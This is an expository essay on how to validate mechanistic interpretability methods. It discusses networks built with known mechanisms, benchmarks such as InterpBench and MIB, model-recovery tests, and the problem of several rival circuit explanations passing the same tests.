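The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Her idea involves both the probability that a true hypothesis passes and the probability that a false one does. Suppose one method passes 95% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, while another passes 99% and 80%. The second method rarely rejects a correct explanation, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. If a hypothesis had an even chance of being true beforehand, a pass raises that chance to 95% with the first method and only 55% with the second.

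Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers try their method on systems whose design is known, to find out how likely it is to detect that a mechanism is absent. That likelihood also depends on what the system does instead of using the mechanism. Even if untrained networks nearly always fail a test, the test might still pass a close rival of the true mechanism most of the time. The interventions for the coset account did so in networks that couldn't have been using cosets.

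### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, so they could record or remove any of them while the chip started one of three video games. They already knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers.

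None of the methods led to that explanation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game, but they do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

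Recordings were misleading too. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting that brightness. Another method, Granger causality, checks whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but during one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. Those variables are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip computes.

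Jonas and Kording judged the results against the design of a single chip, so their study gives no error rates. The test was also hard, because starting a game uses many functions at once. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated one operation. They also think that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, if someone had one. Their results show that these methods are poor at discovering an unknown mechanism, but not whether researchers could use them to choose between two rivals already described.

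Artificial neural networks resemble brains more closely than a processor does, and in 2023 Grace Lindsay and David Bau argued for using artificial systems to test neuroscience methods. Interpretability researchers have difficulty obtaining a network whose mechanism they know.

### Transformers compiled from programs

One way to get a network whose mechanism is known is to write the mechanism first. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that move information between positions become attention heads, and operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers.

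For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Compiled networks are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas ordinary networks often pack many variables into the same ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a compression of these dimensions, penalizing departures from the original network's output or any layer's activations. The network for the "x" program still worked when they reduced its 14 dimensions to six.

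A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' activations had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The original network stored each number's target position as a list with a single 1, such as (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed network apparently stored the position as one number, so its program no longer described it exactly, even though the training had penalised such changes. A researcher who still trusted the program could have marked a correct analysis as wrong.

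Compiled networks also make it possible to automate the analysis. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover a compiled transformer's program from its weights. It reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of tests, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. They count an equivalent program as a valid result. That standard is too loose for choosing between rival mechanisms, because different mechanisms can compute the same function, as the two XOR algorithms do. Some of the equivalent programs may differ only trivially from the originals, but others may describe a rival mechanism.

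### Networks trained to follow a given circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other was a simplified version of the circuit researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John.

They began with an existing method that assigns each step of the circuit to a part of the network. During training, the method makes interchange interventions on both the circuit and the network and penalises the network when the results differ. But it never intervenes on parts of the network that have no assigned step, so those parts can interfere with the output.

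Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ in one unit. That unit holds $3x+2$, but two spare units hold $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping the main unit gives $17+1-1=17$, as the circuit predicts. But swapping the first spare unit changes the output from 5 to $5+5-1=9$, even though that unit is outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for output changes caused by swapping units outside the circuit. They trained their main networks until every swap in the circuit had the predicted result on held-out inputs and no swap outside it changed the answer.

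Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages also had no effect, but setting some of them to zero had an effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The networks are trained using interchange interventions, so tests on them could also favour methods that use similar interventions.

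They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The ranking's score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 networks with known mechanisms. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between these two methods. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each intervention's effect. ACDC did not differ significantly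 from a refined version of attribution patching that averages several gradients. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

A method can make many errors and still have a respectable AUROC. Suppose a circuit contains 10 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a method selects eight of them along with 20% of the other 990. Calculated from that single cut-off, its AUROC would be 0.8, but only about 4% of the 206 connections it selected would belong to the circuit.

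### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a larger scale, mostly with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. It keeps a circuit, replaces the activations outside it with those from an altered input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of many sizes and averages the gap between each circuit's preference and the full model's. This average is called the circuit–model distance, and the best score is 0.

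One column of the results does measure recovery. For this, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to complete the sentences about Mary and John with a known circuit, as in InterpBench. The table compares recovery in that network with faithfulness on the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small:

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
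|---|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, altered inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined attribution patching, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Refined attribution patching, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |

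Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the ranking was poor because they ran this slow method on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination. Attribution patching with average activations recovered the known circuit well but produced circuits with poor faithfulness.

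The two columns come from different networks, and the recovery column from only one, so they can't show that faithfulness and recovery conflict in general. But they are a reason not to treat a faithful circuit as the true one until someone has compared the two measures on many networks with known circuits.

The benchmark's other track tests methods for locating a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a model adds column by column and carries the 1, replacing that carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search trains directions for such swaps. In Llama-3.1, its swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. In Gemma-2, the method did no better than chance.

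Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether these models lack a carry variable or encode one in a way the method can't find. Vilas and colleagues' question is meant to expose this ambiguity. Running the same search on networks known to have a carry variable, and on accurate networks known to lack one, would show how much a low score counts against a carry variable.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from teams that tried to improve on these methods. One team discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. Its circuits for the Mary and John sentences were at a distance of 0.02 from GPT-2 Small and 0.01 from Qwen-2.5, matching the best earlier scores. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, its distance was 0.45, worse than an earlier method's 0.09.

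Another team combined the scores of four methods and did best on a second measure, which is higher when circuits prefer the right answer more strongly. The combined method scored 2.43 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. A score above 1 means that the circuits, averaged across their sizes, prefer the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, perhaps because they leave out components that work against that answer. Such circuits may help someone who wants to know what improves the model's performance, but they don't describe how the model normally reaches its answer.

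Arad and colleagues list no score for the new methods on the known circuit, so they have shown gains in faithfulness but not in recovering that circuit. Nonlinear methods brought large improvements in locating variables. Testing these methods on known networks is even more important, because they allow more flexible alignment maps.

### Model recovery for interpretability

These tests mostly ask whether a method finds the right components. To choose between rival mechanisms, a researcher also needs to know how often the method picks the wrong rival. Psychologists measure this with model recovery, as in the confusion matrix for the five models of a gambler, and the same procedure can work for networks:

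1. Write each rival as a program that makes clear which steps it performs and what intermediate values it computes.
2. Build many networks for each rival, with different random starting points. They should match the network of interest in architecture and accuracy, so that nobody can identify them by their size or their mistakes.
3. Build some equally accurate networks that use none of the listed mechanisms.
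4. Check that each network works as intended, preferably with a different kind of evidence from the method under test.
5. Fix the analysis in advance, including the scores that will count as a verdict for each rival and those that will count as undecided.
6. Have someone remove the labels, and let others analyse the networks without knowing which is which.
7. Tabulate the verdicts against the labels.
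8. Analyse the network of interest in exactly the same way, and use the table to decide how far to trust the verdict.

Suppose a team does this with 20 networks of each kind and gets these invented results:

| Mechanism built in | Verdict A | Verdict B | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If A and B were the only possibilities, and equally likely, a verdict for A would be right 18 times out of 21, or 86% of the time. If all three rows were equally likely, it would be right only 18 times out of 29, or 62%. The third row shows that the method often gives a verdict for A when the mechanism is neither A nor B. This row can't cover every unlisted mechanism, but leaving it out would amount to assuming that there are none.

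The number of networks tested also matters. Even if the method had made no mistakes on 20 networks, its true error rate could easily be 10%, since a method with that error rate gets all 20 right about 12% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues come close to the first part of this procedure. They built the networks and scored the methods against known answers, but the methods had to find a circuit's connections rather than choose between two algorithms for the same task. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler does name an algorithm, but they tested it on compiled networks. In similar work on a tiny scale, He and colleagues calculated how many recordings it would take to tell which of two constructed networks was the true one.

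Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different attention rates, but they classified the networks as Clocks or Pizzas using the same measures that a recovery test would need to check. The permutation-tracking networks of Li, Guo and Andreas are more promising because their training history (whether they were trained on parity first) suggests a label that doesn't depend on the interventions. A blind analysis of many such networks would be close to a full recovery test.

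### Whether built networks are too easy

The main objection to testing methods on built networks is that these networks are simpler than ordinary ones. Those in InterpBench are small and perform one task each, while a language model uses the same components for thousands of tasks. A method's error rate could therefore be much higher on a language model than on a built network.

Researchers who build such networks largely accept this. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Jonas and Kording answer the objection that a brain is not a processor with a similar argument. Their chip had only one type of transistor and no randomness, and they had complete access to it, so they see little reason to expect the same methods to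 work better on a brain.

This reply is convincing only if the built system is easier in every way that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks had been trained until every swap gave the right result. That may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might do better on ordinary networks. A failure on a built network therefore needs an explanation before it counts against a method.

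Another reply is to make the networks more realistic. The weights in InterpBench are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. In 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues also measured the networks' accuracy after removing the components that ACDC had rejected. As they varied how much ACDC rejected, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks followed that of ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's did. Gupta and colleagues propose training each network to implement many circuits at once, which would address the objection more directly.

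Researchers could instead test their methods on circuits that people have found in ordinary language models. These tests are more realistic, but the correct answer is no longer known for certain. The published circuit may be incomplete or wrong, so a method that gives a different result could be correcting a mistake.

Ordinary trained networks can be used to estimate one of the two probabilities, how often a false hypothesis passes. The architecture or the task sometimes rules out a mechanism even though nobody knows which one the network uses. For example, a single layer of linear attention can't divide, and a network that adds modulo 53 can't use the cosets of a smaller subgroup. A method that reports an excluded mechanism is wrong, however messy the network is, and counting these mistakes over many trained networks would give the estimate. Built networks would then be needed mainly to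 estimate how often a true hypothesis passes.

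## Exhaustive search, and choosing among explanations that pass every test

Tests on built networks cover only the explanations that somebody thought of. When a network is small enough, researchers can instead list every explanation of a given kind and count how many pass. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks of a few neurons that compute logic functions such as XOR, and almost never found that only one explanation passed.

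### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They first ran every subnetwork on its own and kept the ones that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They chose a threshold that divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and looked for gates that would produce those values from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The network had 85 of these circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

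They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values such that every interchange intervention had the predicted result. To limit double counting, they kept only what they call minimal mappings, leaving out any that a larger perfect mapping already covered. They found 159 minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

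The numbers grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit interpretations and 8 minimal mappings. With five neurons in each layer, the medians were 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 mappings. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

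Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers had only three neurons each, and they found 3,209 perfect circuits in those layers alone. Each of these forms a perfect circuit for the full network when combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network must have at least as many.

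### What counts as a separate explanation

These counts depend heavily on the definitions. Some choices make them too low. In the comparisons across networks, for instance, the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network, and they never mapped a single gate to several neurons when interpreting a circuit. Other choices make them too high, since two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect.

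For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. The first two use the same threshold for every neuron, so they assign the same 0s and 1s on every input. They differ only in what they call the output gate. If P and Q are the two neurons feeding into it, one interpretation calls the gate "not P" and the other "Q and not P". These gates disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in this circuit. If we count interpretations as the same when they assign the same values, there are six instead of 24.

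The algorithms in that network overlap too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and requires both results to be true. Another computes "neither" and "both", and requires both results to be false. The second is the first with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, and it maps to the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair that differs from the first only by checking "A or B" a second time.

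Some ambiguity remains after this pruning. Either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could hold the value of "A or B". In the circuit with 24 interpretations, a first-layer neuron can also represent "not both" or "neither", depending on the threshold. Its activation must therefore have at least three levels, for zero, one and two active inputs. The neuron seems to carry something like a count, and each interpretation captures only part of that count because the researchers allowed only two values.

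The large totals therefore exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are. But the paper's conclusion requires only two incompatible explanations that pass every test, and it found those in nearly every network. Better training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Adding noise to the inputs during training lowered the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000 and left the average number of mappings at about 10. Even untrained networks that computed a logic function by chance had several explanations.

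### Searches in language models

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a language model, but several teams have searched a limited part of one. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 Small and in five similar models, using the sentences about Mary and John. In their recurrent networks, they also found a drawback of measuring a circuit by the smallest set that passes a threshold, which is that further training can push a set across the threshold while accuracy stays the same.

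*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This may be because a small change is enough to tip an uncertain answer, and many sets of neurons could produce that change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. So the problem also occurs in language models, although these searches can't establish how many explanations a whole model has.

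### Alignment maps without limits

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to neurons. Other researchers used a trained alignment map to determine how the activations encode each variable, which makes the problem much worse if the map can be any function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such unrestricted maps can perfectly align almost any algorithm for a task with almost any network that performs it.

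Suppose, for example, that a network adds three numbers, and someone wrongly claims that a certain layer holds the sum of the last two. The researcher uses the alignment map to translate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate, and translates everything back.

1. For the base input 1 + 2 + 3, the map recognises the activations, because no other input produces the same ones. It writes 5 in the first coordinate and uses the others to record which input this was.
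2. For the source input 4 + 5 + 7, it writes 12 in the first coordinate.
3. The researcher puts the 12 into the base run. The coordinates now combine 12 with the record of 1 + 2 + 3, which no real input ever does.
4. The map is therefore free to translate this combination into any activations it likes. It chooses activations from which the network outputs 13.

The false claim predicts 1 + 12 = 13, so it passes. The same method works for every pair of inputs and for any other algorithm that adds correctly, because the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

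The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
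- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because a model may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice. The proof's main limitation is that it does not establish whether anyone could find the map from a limited number of examples.

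### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The non-linear maps were invertible neural networks, which can translate in both directions.

In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and reported whether both pairs matched or neither did, as opposed to only one. One proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then combines the results. With linear maps, its IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that this layer no longer held the results of the two checks in a usable form. With non-linear maps, its IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even on an untrained network.

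For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from the copy, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues think that their map was too small, because the layer did seem to contain the vector. Training can fail to find a perfect map even when one exists, so the practical danger is somewhat smaller than the theorem suggests.

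The other main experiment used sentences like the ones about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do this task, but non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm with them. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start.

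These results make it hard to maintain that a high IIA alone shows that a network uses an algorithm. An untrained model can't do the task, so it has no ability to explain. The maps had apparently learned to do the task themselves, much as a non-linear probe can compute an XOR that the network never computes.

A further experiment suggests a partial remedy, which is to test the map on new names. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, as we would expect if the map only looks up familiar inputs. This check is easy to run and fairly severe.

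### Simplicity and completeness

In the XOR network with four passing formulas, preferring the simplest explanation rules out the two that check "A or B" twice. But it can't decide which of two neurons holds "A or B", because both answers are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

Making the network itself simpler doesn't help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks with methods that encourage sparse connections, and found that this was only weakly linked to having a unique circuit. A preference for simple explanations would be better justified if training reliably produced simple mechanisms, but some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks drifted from a general rule towards memorising.

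Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that an explanation should account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. This would help with the neuron that has three levels, because "not both" and "neither" each leave some of its values unexplained and would have to give way to a description with a count. Someone who says that "A or B" is in one neuron would also have to explain what the other neuron does.

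The rule is hard to apply to a language model, whose activations carry information for thousands of other tasks. It also doesn't exclude false explanations when the alignment map is unrestricted. In the addition example, the map could give the first number its own coordinate, then translate every combination of coordinate values into activations that lead to the right total, whatever the leftover coordinates contain. The explanation would account for every coordinate but still be false.

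### Restricting the alignment map

Most researchers already restrict the map to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues' results give some support to this choice. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as expected if the map depends on what the model has learned. But they admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy.

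A linear map finds only variables that the network encodes linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no pretrained language model was then known to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form. It also cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, where a linear search would miss a real mechanism. But in Othello-GPT, linear probes failed because researchers were looking for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". When a linear map fails, it may be better to reconsider the variable before trying a more flexible map.

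Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason, as in the dispute over directions that work through dormant pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map combines causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding another linear step increased the risk of finding these false pathways.

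Several explanations of the XOR network remained even under the stricter requirement that each variable be assigned to a single neuron. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't tell us where each variable is, so it also requires each variable to have a separate block of coordinates.

The map therefore needs some restriction, but researchers still need to check what the restricted map does. They could report the IIA of increasingly flexible maps on the trained network, on an untrained one, and on inputs unlike those used to train the map. A linear map that scores 90% on the trained network and 50% on the untrained one is better evidence than a non-linear map that scores 100% on both.

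### Several criteria and explanatory virtues

Vilas and colleagues also propose requiring several kinds of evidence at once. How much this helps depends on how independent the tests' errors are. If each of two tests passes 20% of false explanations, only 4% pass both when the errors are independent, but 20% do when the errors are the same. Circuit accuracy and IIA are both measured from the network's final output, so they are likely to pass some of the same false explanations. A check on the weights or a compact proof would add more evidence than a second test based on the output.

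Philosophers also judge explanations by their virtues, the qualities that make one better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress compression and generalisation. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements and also predict its next swing. Compression alone isn't enough, since a compressed computer file doesn't help anyone understand its contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and to describe structures that are really in the network.

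The most relevant virtue they describe for choosing between rivals is explanatory faithfulness, the extent to which the intermediate states an explanation predicts for each layer match the network's activations. Matching outputs isn't enough. They argue that every network has a unique ideal explanation of this kind, which they call its ur-explanation, and that researchers should try to approximate it.

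Faithfulness would distinguish two algorithms that agree only in their outputs. But an algorithm predicts a value such as "A or B is true", while the network has a number such as 0.7, so comparing them still requires an alignment map. A unique ideal explanation may well exist, but we could still be unable to tell which of several simplified explanations is closest to it.

Virtues can also conflict, for instance when the simpler of two explanations is less accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, favours compact proofs, which at least measure both simplicity and accuracy.

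### Prediction and control

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that perhaps we shouldn't care which explanation is true, as long as the one we use lets us predict and control the network. They note that this view would settle part of the dispute over dormant pathways.

But whether an explanation succeeds depends on where we test it. Sutter and colleagues' maps gave excellent control over sentences with familiar names but poor control over sentences with new ones. In the copying example from the first section, one of the two mechanisms fails when the distance changes. A practical standard must therefore state which inputs and interventions the explanation needs to cover. If that range is wide enough, many of the rivals will fail.

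Even then, being able to control a model's output doesn't mean we can explain how the model works. A non-linear map can make an untrained model give the right name after a swap. Someone with a purely practical standard could accept this as a success, but it can't explain how the model does the task, because the model can't do the task.

### Treating rivals as equivalent

The two XOR formulas that differ only in their labels describe the same neurons with the same effects, so we can count them as one explanation instead of choosing between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly describes its Pythia circuits as samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. Treating circuits as interchangeable is less safe when the evidence comes only from their outputs, because two circuits could compute the same function by different algorithms, which would make them real rivals.

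Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a more demanding definition. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, called Congruity, estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that play no part in the task.
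2. Measure how well a linear function can translate between the internal representations of two networks.
3. Ask whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as it is to the second network. Ask the same about the second network.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and count the number of "yes" answers, $s$. The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the networks share an interpretation, about half the answers should be "yes", so $s/n$ and the score should both be close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If 60% of the answers are "yes", the score is 0.8.

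To test the method on known mechanisms, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks from each program. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is close to a model-recovery test, and it shows that the method can separate at least some rivals that are similarly accurate.

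For the sentences about Mary and John, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits. It also suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

The method compares two networks, so researchers can't use it to decide which of two explanations of a single network is right. Its first step also requires them to know which components don't matter, and the studies that counted circuits show that this question can have several answers.

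Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that link the similarity of representations to the similarity of interpretations. Leaving out some error terms, the upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two interpretations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the networks' representations. Each $\kappa$ measures how much the networks that implement an interpretation can differ. A very abstract interpretation has many implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and similar representations reveal little. Allowing every possible alignment map can make $\kappa$ as large as possible, which is another way to see why Sutter and colleagues' maps are uninformative.

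### Whether evidence has to single out one explanation

Philosophers call this problem contrastive underdetermination, and they disagree about whether evidence can, or should, always single out one theory. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions make identical predictions. The Lagrangian version works out an object's motion from a quantity added up along its whole path, while the Hamiltonian version uses the object's position, momentum and energy at each moment.

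One could say these are two notations for one theory, since physicists know how to translate between them. One could also say they describe the world as made of different things, so at most one can be right. Pluralists point out that explanations often coexist because they have different purposes or work at different levels, but this doesn't help with rival mechanisms, which have the same purpose and work at the same level.

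Rival explanations of a network are usually easier to tell apart than the two versions of mechanics. Interventions can separate rivals even when they agree on every output, unless a researcher can adjust the alignment map after every result, as the processes were adjusted in Anderson's mimicking model. Underdetermination can also last for practical reasons. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general, so a decisive test might exist that no one can find.

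People may expect a single explanation partly out of mental habit. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological work on people's preference for one coherent story, and list interpretability papers that refer to "the circuit" for a task without showing that there is only one.

### How to report an underdetermined claim

When the evidence doesn't decide between rivals, a report should say so in a way that helps the next researcher. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, an online guide to grading interpretability claims, defines such a claim in terms of probability. For two explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

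$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The claim is underdetermined when the first ratio on the right is close to 1. Any preference for one explanation then comes from what the researcher believed beforehand. This can happen even when the evidence is excellent, so the guide records underdetermination separately from the strength of the evidence.

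The guide requires a list of all the rivals and their predictions, the evidence for each, the reason this evidence doesn't separate them, and at least one experiment that would. Its example is a circuit that completes the documentation of a Python function. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it might copy a name from a fixed distance. The proposed test puts the names in a different order from the arguments. The example doesn't meet the guide's standard, because it mentions that the predictions differ but leaves out the predictions themselves. It also gives the network as GPT-2 Small, although the circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only transformer.

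An entry for Model B, the modular addition network with ordinary attention, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B adds the angles of its two inputs, as a Clock does |
| Rival | It combines some Clock-like multiplication with a Pizza-like midpoint |
| Evidence for the claim | With one circle, accuracy doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs |
| Evidence for the rival | The MLP layer's inputs form a disc, and gradient symmetricity is 33%, between the values expected for the two pure algorithms |
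| Why this doesn't decide | Attention also affects the logits directly, without passing through the MLP layer |
| Discriminating test | Replace one circle's part of the state after attention with the same part from another pair with the same sum |
| Predictions | An exact Clock's logits stay the same, and a mixture's logits change |
| Scope | One trained network, adding modulo 59 |

A report that relies on an alignment map should also state what kind of map it allowed and how well maps of that kind performed on an untrained network. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many rival explanations would have passed.

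The guide lists three ways to resolve such a claim. The test may favour one rival. The rivals may turn out to be the same explanation in different words, as with the relabelled XOR formulas. Or a new explanation may cover what was right in both. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues attempted this for the networks that compose permutations.
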